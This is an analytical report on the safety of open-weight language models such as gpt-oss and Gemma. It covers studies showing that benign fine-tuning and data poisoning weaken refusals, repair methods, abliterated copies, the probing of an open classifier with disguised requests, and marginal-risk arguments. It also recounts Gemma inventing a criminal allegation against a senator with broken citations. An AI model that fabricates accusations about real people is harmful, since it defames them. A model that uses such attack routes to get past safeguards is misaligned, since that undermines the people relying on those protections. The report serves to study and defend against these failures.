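The most systematic recent measurements come from *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers fine-tuned eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters to produce 138 versions, each trained on 1,600 harmless examples. The examples came from three datasets of general instructions or coding requests, one of school maths problems and one of medical exam questions. The researchers then sent every version 288 plainly harmful requests. The attack success rate rose by at least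 10 percentage points in 84 of the 138 versions.

| Model | Attack success rate before | Versions that rose by 10 points or more | Rate in those versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7% | 9 of 15 | 34.0–59.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, training all weights | 0.7% | 9 of 9 | 53.5–84.4% |
| Ministral 8B | 24.3% | 9 of 15 | 46.2–91.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 9 of 15 | 13.2–21.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (mixture of experts) | 0.7% | 9 of 15 | 11.1–21.9% |
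| Gemma 3 12B | 7.3% | 4 of 15 | 18.1–23.6% |

The researchers used LoRA in every row except the second. Gemma 3 held up better than the other models, and some of its fine-tuned versions became safer than the original. The study doesn't show whether this is because of Gemma's teacher, its reinforcement learning or something else. The study didn't include gpt-oss.

The kind of data made a large difference. Alpaca, a popular set of general instructions, weakened refusals in all 21 LoRA versions of the seven conventional models, typically by 22 points. The maths and medical questions mostly had little effect on refusals, although maths training raised OLMo-2-13B's rate by 23 to 35 points. General instructions may weaken refusals more than maths problems do because they train a model to do whatever a user asks.

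Maths data is not reliably safe, however. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety after fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on the same collection of maths problems, where Cao and colleagues found almost none. The difference may depend on how long and how intensively each group trained the model. When Cao and colleagues repeated a run with only the random seed changed, the attack success rate also varied, typically by 5 points and once by 26. An operator who retrains a model on the same data therefore has to test it again.

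To see what changes inside a model, Cao and colleagues used a linear probe, a simple formula that turns the model's internal activity into a score for how harmful a request is. They fitted the probe on the original model and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. They measured how well it separated the two kinds of request as:

d′ = (average score for harmful requests − average score for harmless ones) / spread of the scores

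At the last token of the request, the probe separated harmful from harmless requests as well as it had in the original model, even in a version that complied with 91.7 percent of the harmful ones. The separation weakened a few tokens later, at the end of the chat markers, just before the model begins its answer. In versions with weakened refusals, d′, a measure of this separation, fell there to a median of 38 percent of its original value, compared with 87 percent in the others. Only the harmful requests had shifted, towards the harmless side.

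So the fine-tuned models still contained the information needed to recognise a harmful request, but they refused such requests less often. This fits Budathoki and colleagues' finding that training on harmless chats disturbs the link between the chat markers and refusing. It also suggests that a repair needn't reteach the model what is harmful. But the probe shows only what information is present, and a model may not use all of it.

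The safety losses measured in public fine-tunes are smaller than in these laboratory ones. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) tested models that other people had made from Llama 3.2 1B and published online. These models scored an average of 4.9 points lower than Meta's chat version on a set of safety tests. But that average includes Meta's raw pre-trained model, which hadn't been through the chat version's safety training, and without it the loss is about 3.1 points. Individual results ranged from a loss of 14 points to a gain of 6. A second group, based on a small Qwen model, showed no average loss of safety. Han and Takahashi chose well-documented models, so undocumented ones could be worse. Some modified copies of open models that circulate publicly no longer refuse harmful requests.

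### Repairing a fine-tuned model

An operator can try to restore a weakened model's refusals without losing the skill that the fine-tuning added. Open weights help because the operator can still copy from the original model.

*On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (Guo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses two teachers. The original model supplies the target probabilities for harmful prompts, and the fine-tuned model supplies them for examples of the new task. The student starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model, so it mainly has to change how it handles harmful prompts. The paper calls this on-policy distillation, but its algorithm corrects the student on stored examples and includes no step where the student writes its own.

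The researchers tested the method on models they had poisoned by mixing 1,500 harmful examples into ordinary training data, such as database queries. Poisoning raised the attack success rate of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to about 63 percent. The repair lowered it to between 5.1 and 5.6 percent when the researchers used the model's normal chat format, compared with 2.4 percent for the original model. The repaired model also kept its skill at database queries, which some older methods ruined even though they restored refusals. The repair took about 16 minutes in one test on Gemma, so computing time is no obstacle for a business that can already fine-tune a model.

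A repaired Llama 2 model had an attack success rate of 2.4 percent in its normal prompt format and 19.7 percent in a bare one, which Guo and colleagues take as evidence that the repair depends on the format. But the original Llama 2, before any poisoning, already had a rate of 18.6 percent in the bare format, so in this case the repair seems to have returned the model almost exactly to where it started, including this weakness.

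Han and Takahashi's approach needs no training. They compare the original model's internal activity on different kinds of prompts to find a direction associated with safe behaviour, then package it as a patch, a small file of weight changes that works on many models with the same base. On the Llama group, the patch raised safety scores by about 8.5 points, more than fine-tuning had lowered them, with little increase in refusals of harmless requests. It also improved safety on the Qwen group, but with a larger increase in those refusals and a larger loss of general ability. Han and Takahashi don't claim that the patch resists an attacker who adapts to it.

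These repairs happen only if somebody decides to make them. *SafeTune* (2026), a software library for finding and repairing lost safety, is meant for the developer who did the fine-tuning, whom it describes as "best positioned" to measure the damage. *SafeTune* leaves open whether a repair survives further fine-tuning, and whether its advice works on a model from a stranger who kept no training records. An operator who downloads such a model has to test it without knowing what changed. Better safety training by the original developer, such as the on-policy distillation that Shang and colleagues tested, can reduce the need for repair.

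### Google's withdrawal of Gemma from AI Studio

In the autumn of 2025, Google tried to limit the damage from Gemma, an open model it had already released. At a Senate hearing on 29 October, Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, complained that Gemma had invented criminal allegations about a conservative activist. In a letter to Google's chief executive dated the next day, Blackburn (2025) reported that Gemma had also made up an accusation of sexual misconduct in answer to a question about her. The answer placed the events during a state Senate campaign in 1987, but her campaign was in 1998. No such accusation existed, and the links Gemma cited led to error pages and unrelated articles.

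Google announced late on Friday 31 October that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio, a website where developers can try its models in a browser. Blackburn had published the letter hours earlier, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Removes Gemma Models From AI Studio After GOP Senator's Complaint*. Google said it hadn't meant Gemma to answer consumers' factual questions, and it kept the model available to developers through its programming interface, according to Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025).

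The withdrawal therefore stopped people from questioning Gemma on one website. It didn't affect the programming interface, though Google runs that too and could have closed it or screened the answers. It couldn't affect copies on other people's computers, or the apps that other companies had built on them. Blackburn made the same point in a second letter, quoted in her office's release *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire* (2025), writing that the model "has not been contained". She demanded that Google shut its models down until it could control them. Google could have shut down Gemini, but not Gemma.

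Blackburn also reported that Gemini, asked the same question, invented no allegations. She concluded that Google had released Gemma without safeguards it already knew how to build. That is plausible for the copy in AI Studio, which Google could have surrounded with the same filters as a consumer product, but less convincing for the weights. A single question can't show whether safeguards or something else made the difference. Gemini is a larger model that knows more facts, and it may have searched the web. Google had also had three weeks since the first letter to correct the answer to that question.

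The tools that developers have released might not have prevented the answer either. A classifier like gpt-oss-safeguard judges whether a message breaks a policy, but it can't tell a true accusation from a false one without checking the facts. An operator could write a policy that blocks every criminal allegation about a named person, but then the model couldn't discuss real convictions. Connecting the model to a search tool and requiring working links would address the error more directly.

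Gemma was back in AI Studio about five months later, when Google released Gemma 4 in April 2026 and offered the two largest versions there. By then people had downloaded Gemma models more than 400 million times and published over 100,000 variants, any of which could have kept the old model's tendency to produce made-up facts.

OpenAI could not have made even a limited withdrawal like Google's, because it doesn't offer gpt-oss in ChatGPT or through its own API. Someone who finds defamatory claims about themselves in gpt-oss's output can fill in a form on OpenAI's website, but to have the model taken offline they would have to persuade whoever is running the copy that produced the claims.

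## Whether reuse makes a small open-model safety budget enough

An open model's safety budget is what its developer spends on making it safe, excluding the cost of tools, methods and data already developed for earlier models. This budget can be small and still cover everything the open model needs if the flagship's safety work carries over, but it will also be small if the developer skips necessary work.

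### A simple cost model

The shared cost, F, pays for things the company can use on many models, such as written policies, data filters, test questions and training software. The cost of adaptation, A, covers fitting them to the open model: rechecking a filter on new data, running the safety training and tests, and fixing whatever fails. The remaining cost, O, is for work that only an open release needs, such as retraining the model as an attacker would. The open model's own safety budget is:

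B = A + O

A company with no earlier model to draw on must also pay F. Here are three invented companies, with costs in millions of dollars.

| | Company X | Company Y | Company Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared tools and methods | 0 (flagship paid 40) | 0 (flagship paid 40) | 40 |
| Adapting them to the open model | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Work that only an open release needs | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Open model's own safety budget | 4 | 4 | 44 |

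Company X has done all the safety work that Company Z has, for an eleventh of the money. Company Y has spent as much as X, but its tools fitted the open model badly. Adapting them used up the budget, so Y never tested what an attacker could do. Someone who saw only how much each company spent would think X and Y were equally careful and Z was far more careful than either.

Accounting choices can also change the total. If X spread the flagship's $40 million equally over five models, it would charge $8 million to the open model and report a budget of $12 million for the same work. Readers would therefore learn little from a published total unless the company also said which work the total covered.

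Reuse can also lower the cost of safety work that only an open release needs, as it did when OpenAI used its existing training system to attack gpt-oss.

The model leaves out costs that fall on other people. Suppose 1,000 businesses run Company X's open model, and each must spend $20,000 on classifiers and testing to make it suitable for customers. Together they would spend $20 million, five times X's own budget. With a closed model, X could build those protections once for everyone. Part of X's apparent saving may therefore be a cost shifted to its users, some of whom won't pay for the protections.

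### What is known about actual spending

Neither OpenAI nor Google gives a figure for safety spending in its main reports on gpt-oss, Gemma 3 and Gemma 4. The best available clues are OpenAI's delays in the summer of 2025 and the people and tests it mentions.

OpenAI delayed its open model twice. It postponed the planned June release because of what Sam Altman called "something unexpected and quite amazing", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’*. That delay isn't evidence of safety spending. In July, a week before the new launch date, Altman announced a second delay "to run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas", BGR reported. OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August, about three weeks after the July launch date.

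The second delay shows that OpenAI was willing to hold back a nearly finished product for safety reasons. The Decoder quotes Aidan Clark calling the model "phenomenal" at the time. But Altman's wording suggests that OpenAI had been about to launch without the extra tests. We also can't tell from the three weeks whether five people were working on safety or fifty.

The list of contributors doesn't settle this, because OpenAI names 124 people in the gpt-oss model card, including Altman, without saying who worked on safety. It does give numbers for outside help: the three reviewers, the twelve experts who took its new troubleshooting test, and the 19 scientists with PhDs who provided the human scores for ProtocolQA.

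The only sum of money in OpenAI's launch announcement is a $500,000 prize fund for people who found new safety problems in gpt-oss, with judges from OpenAI and other leading labs. That is about 12 percent of the $4.2 million that the computing for gpt-oss-120b would have cost at $2 per chip-hour. The contest began when OpenAI released the weights, so its findings couldn't improve the copies people had already downloaded. But OpenAI promised to turn the confirmed findings into a public set of test questions that any company can use on its next model, so money spent on one open model can add to the tools that later models share.

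Google has revealed less than OpenAI. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* mentions a partnership with "internal safety and responsible AI teams" but gives no staff numbers, hours or costs. OpenAI paid for some work that only an open release needs, but outsiders can't tell whether Google did.

### The case that a small budget is enough

Since the sums are unknown, the argument has to depend on what the work achieved. A developer who thinks a small budget is adequate can offer four premises:

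- By default, the open model behaves as safely as its closed sibling.
- The open model stays below the developer's danger thresholds even after an attacker modifies it.
- Comparable open models already exist, so the release adds little risk.
- The people who deploy the model add the safeguards it lacks.

Different premises matter for different harms. When a business runs gpt-oss, the model's default behaviour and any safeguards the business adds protect its customers. Neither will stop an attacker who runs a modified copy at home. To dismiss that danger, the developer has to show that the modified model is too weak to cause severe harm, or that attackers could already get equivalent help elsewhere.

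OpenAI's tests provide the best evidence that open models behave like their closed siblings by default, since gpt-oss-120b refused harmful requests at least as reliably as o4-mini in most categories. They also provide the best evidence against it, because both gpt-oss models were much worse than o4-mini at keeping system messages secret. Checking this premise costs a developer little, because it already has the tests and only has to run them on the open model and publish the scores. Google has not published such scores for Gemma 4.

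It costs much more to find out whether a modified model stays below the thresholds. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI retrained gpt-oss as an attacker might, and it still did worse than o3 on most of the biology and hacking tests. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that hundreds of "abliterated" versions of gpt-oss, copies with the refusals stripped out, have appeared since its release. These copies are consistent with OpenAI's result, because OpenAI had also removed the refusals and then trained the model further. But they show that an attacker can easily find a copy to which the default test scores don't apply.

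Transformer also objects that OpenAI based its decision on "a moving target, tied to internal frameworks". For example, OpenAI chose an expert score as the indicative threshold for its new troubleshooting test. Outsiders can see that the model scored below that threshold, but they didn't set it. The result also depends on the attack methods of 2025. The thresholds are for severe harm, so a model that falls well short of them could still help someone run a fraud or harass a former partner.

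The premise about deployers is most plausible for businesses that could lose customers. They can get a capable classifier, gpt-oss-safeguard, for free. David Krueger, an AI safety professor at the research institute Mila, objects that releasing such models "can help attackers as well as defenders" (Fortune, 2025). An attacker with a copy of the classifier can test disguised requests in private until one gets through, then send only that one to the live service. If the classifier were closed, its owner would have a chance to notice the failed attempts.

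An operator can make this harder by keeping its policy secret, since gpt-oss-safeguard's classification depends on the policy it receives. The more basic problem is that nobody checks whether operators have added any safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a proposal for managing advanced open models, argues for pairing openness with "concrete investments in public and institutional readiness". A developer who counts on such investments needs evidence that others are making them.

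### Marginal risk

The remaining premise is that the release adds little risk because similar models are already available. A 2024 framework, summarised by Stanford CRFM, a centre for research on large AI models, defines the marginal risk of open models as the extra risk of intentional misuse they create compared with closed models or older technology.

Without comparing language models with a web search, a developer might spend heavily to suppress information that anyone could look up. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, discusses an MIT study that raised alarms about bioweapons without making this comparison. When the research organisation RAND and OpenAI made it, people with a language model didn't do significantly better than people with only the internet. Those studies are now old, however, and by July 2025 OpenAI was treating its newest closed products as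 High capability in biology as a precaution.

The answer also depends on the baseline used to measure marginal risk. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the most dangerous models already available. It finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which one they use. RAND's comparison with the internet used a pre-AI baseline, while Google and OpenAI have both used post-AI baselines for their open models.

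#### Google's claim about Gemma 3

Google DeepMind predicted in the Gemma 3 report that the release would have "a negligible effect on the overall risk landscape" because of "the number of larger powerful open models available". It published no comparison of the models' dangerous skills to support this prediction.

The argument that releasing Gemma 3 added little to what was already available is weaker when model size is considered. DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, was the only open model above Gemma 3 27B in the Gemma 3 Technical Report's ranking by human preference. At four bits per parameter, R1's weights would take up about 335 gigabytes, compared with 14.1 for Gemma's. Someone with a good gaming computer could run Gemma but not R1, so the release gave that person something new.

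"The overall risk landscape" also covers accidents, which the Stanford definition leaves out. When Gemma generated a false accusation against Senator Blackburn, the accusation was no less harmful because DeepSeek-R1 existed. Such accidents become more common as more people use a model, even if other models are available. Google doesn't repeat the prediction in the Gemma 4 report.

#### OpenAI's comparison with Qwen and Kimi

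OpenAI tested existing open models and found that they scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of OpenAI's biology tests. It concluded that the release was unlikely to advance what open models could do in biology by much. This is far better evidence than Google offered, but it covers only biology. OpenAI doesn't ask in the model card whether gpt-oss advanced the hacking abilities of open models.

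OpenAI says gpt-oss-120b had the highest score on some biology tests, though no open model was consistently ahead. If one model is better at planning an experiment and another at finding out why it failed, an attacker can use both, so releasing gpt-oss could help that attacker even if it was no better than other open models on average.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, identifies similar conditions for companies that might weaken their safeguards because a rival's are weaker. The logic is the same when a company publishes a model because similar ones are available. The table applies the paper's conditions for misuse to gpt-oss and Gemma.

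| For misuse risk to stay the same | How the condition could fail |
|---|---|
| Attackers already know that the rival model can help them | A release by OpenAI or Google may reach people who had never heard of the rival |
| Attackers can easily switch to the rival model | The rival may need far more hardware |
| Using both models gives attackers no extra benefit | Each model may be better at a different part of the task |

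Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. They also note that companies find it hard to measure a competitor's abilities accurately. This is easier when the competitor's model is open, because a developer can download it and run any test. OpenAI could have fine-tuned Kimi K2 and Qwen3 as thoroughly as gpt-oss, though it would have cost more.

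#### How the accepted level of risk can rise

A series of small increases can add up even if every developer measures marginal risk perfectly. Suppose each one will release a model if it is at most 5 percent more dangerous than the most dangerous open model available, on some agreed scale. If every release uses the full allowance, the level after n releases is:

R = R₀ × 1.05ⁿ

After fifteen releases, the newest model is about 2.08 times as dangerous as the one that started the series, even though no developer has broken the rule and each added only a little danger.

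Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" dynamic. They also describe a faster version, a race to the bottom, in which one careless company lowers the standard and the others follow to avoid losing business. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that a company can make any increase look acceptable by dividing it into smaller steps. If ten companies each add 1 percent in a month, the total rises by about 10 percent.

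A commenter on that post disputed its estimate of how much risk each developer adds, using an extreme example about superintelligence. In the example, three developers each have an 80 percent chance of building a system that could kill everyone, and the first one built has only a 10 percent chance of being safe. The chance of catastrophe is 89.28 percent, compared with 86.4 percent with two developers, so the third adds just 2.88 points. The comment corrects the post's arithmetic but supports its main complaint, because the third developer adds so little only when the other two have already made catastrophe very likely.

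Some other industries also compare new risks with existing ones. Williams and colleagues mention a European transport principle that a new system must be no more dangerous than the best existing practice. That rule becomes stricter as trains get safer. With open models, the comparison tends to become looser, because the baseline risk can rise but almost never falls. Developers can't withdraw old weights, and new models are usually more capable.

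The models discussed here show early signs of this. Google pointed to larger open models when it released Gemma 3 in March 2025. Five months later, OpenAI pointed to DeepSeek R1, Qwen3 and Kimi K2, the last two of which had come out while it was still testing. Any developer can now cite gpt-oss in turn. This shows how quickly the comparison can shift, though it doesn't prove that anyone has lowered a standard.

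A fixed limit would stop the process. OpenAI set one for gpt-oss by requiring the modified model to stay below High whatever its rivals could do. The comparison with Qwen and Kimi was an additional reason to release the model. But a developer can loosen a limit it has set for itself. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks consider marginal risk relative to competitors.

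OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must confirm the facts, conclude that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. That last condition would be hard to meet with an open model, since anyone could remove the safeguards built into it.

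Under the September 2025 version of its framework, Google may adjust its recommended security for a model's weights if public models with weaker security have similar capabilities, or if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks. This appears to allow Google to publish a Gemma model that has reached one of the framework's critical levels.

#### Defenders of open release

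AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that keeping the most capable models behind paywalls because of speculative risks could create "a new form of digital feudalism". It also notes that OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because the model was less capable than the leading closed models, including GPT-5, which came out two days later.

Concentrated power is a serious concern, and an excessive safety budget could contribute to it by making open releases too expensive for all but the largest companies. But the fact that an open model is less capable than closed ones is limited evidence that it is safe, because GPT-5 has protections around it that gpt-oss lacks.

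Marginal risk is a good reason to release a model that adds little to what attackers already have, if the developer has measured the difference and also keeps to a fixed limit. It doesn't justify spending less on testing, because the developer needs the tests to know what the release adds. OpenAI's comparison made its safety work on gpt-oss more expensive. Google saved that money on Gemma 3, but its prediction is less convincing as a result.

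### Inadequate budgets and misleading claims

A safety budget is inadequate if it leaves out work that the release needs. This is separate from whether a company's safety claims are misleading, meaning that they cause reasonable people to believe something false. If Company Y in the earlier example announced that it hadn't tested what attackers could do with its model, its budget would still be inadequate, but its customers would know about the missing tests. Company X did all the necessary work, but it would mislead people if it advertised the open model as being as safe as its flagship app, which has monitoring that the open model lacks.

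OpenAI and Google have both described their open models in terms of their closed ones.

| Claim | What it asserts | What a buyer might wrongly infer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: gpt-oss offers "the same safety standards as our recent proprietary models" | Gpt-oss performed comparably on OpenAI's internal safety tests | It obeys a business's instructions as reliably, comes with the same monitoring, and stays as safe after fine-tuning |
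| Google: Gemma 4 undergoes "the same rigorous safety evaluations as Gemini models" | Google tested both families in the same way | Gemma 4 got the same results and has the same protections in use |

OpenAI supports its claim by saying that gpt-oss models "perform comparably to our frontier models on internal safety benchmarks". Its published scores support this for refusals and known jailbreaks, with some exceptions for the smaller model, but not for the instruction hierarchy, where both open models generally did worse. OpenAI reported that weakness in the model card but not in the announcement.

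"Frontier models" is also generous, because the closed reasoning model in those safety tests was o4-mini, a small model. OpenAI used the more capable o3 for comparison in its tests of dangerous skills. The word "recent" is out of date as well. OpenAI introduced a newer kind of safety training with GPT-5 that same week, and OpenAI says it was adding stronger safeguards for Astra by September 2026, so a business that chooses gpt-oss today gets the standards of August 2025.

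OpenAI published most of what a careful buyer would need. It warned in the announcement that attackers could fine-tune the model, and it said in the model card that businesses may have to add safeguards to match those in its own products. So the claim mainly misleads people who read only the announcement. It would be more accurate to say that gpt-oss refused harmful requests about as reliably as o4-mini in August 2025, followed system messages less reliably, and comes without OpenAI's monitoring.

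Google's claim is harder to test because it is about a procedure, so it could be true even if Gemma 4 had failed every test. It is also unclear from the claim which Gemini models Google means, or whether Google tested them with their safety filters on. Google switched the filters off for Gemma 4, so if it left them on for Gemini, the same questions would have tested Gemma 4 alone but Gemini together with its filters.

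Just before the claim, the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* describes open models as becoming "central to enterprise infrastructure", so Google seems to expect business customers to read it. A bank choosing between Gemma and Gemini could easily take "the same evaluations" to mean the two are equally safe. It might also assume Google had tested whether Gemma 4 would help with weapons and hacking, and found no problem. Google may have done so, but its published description of "targeted" testing doesn't make that clear, and the bank has no scores to check. Google could settle most of these doubts by publishing Gemma 4's results beside Gemini's.
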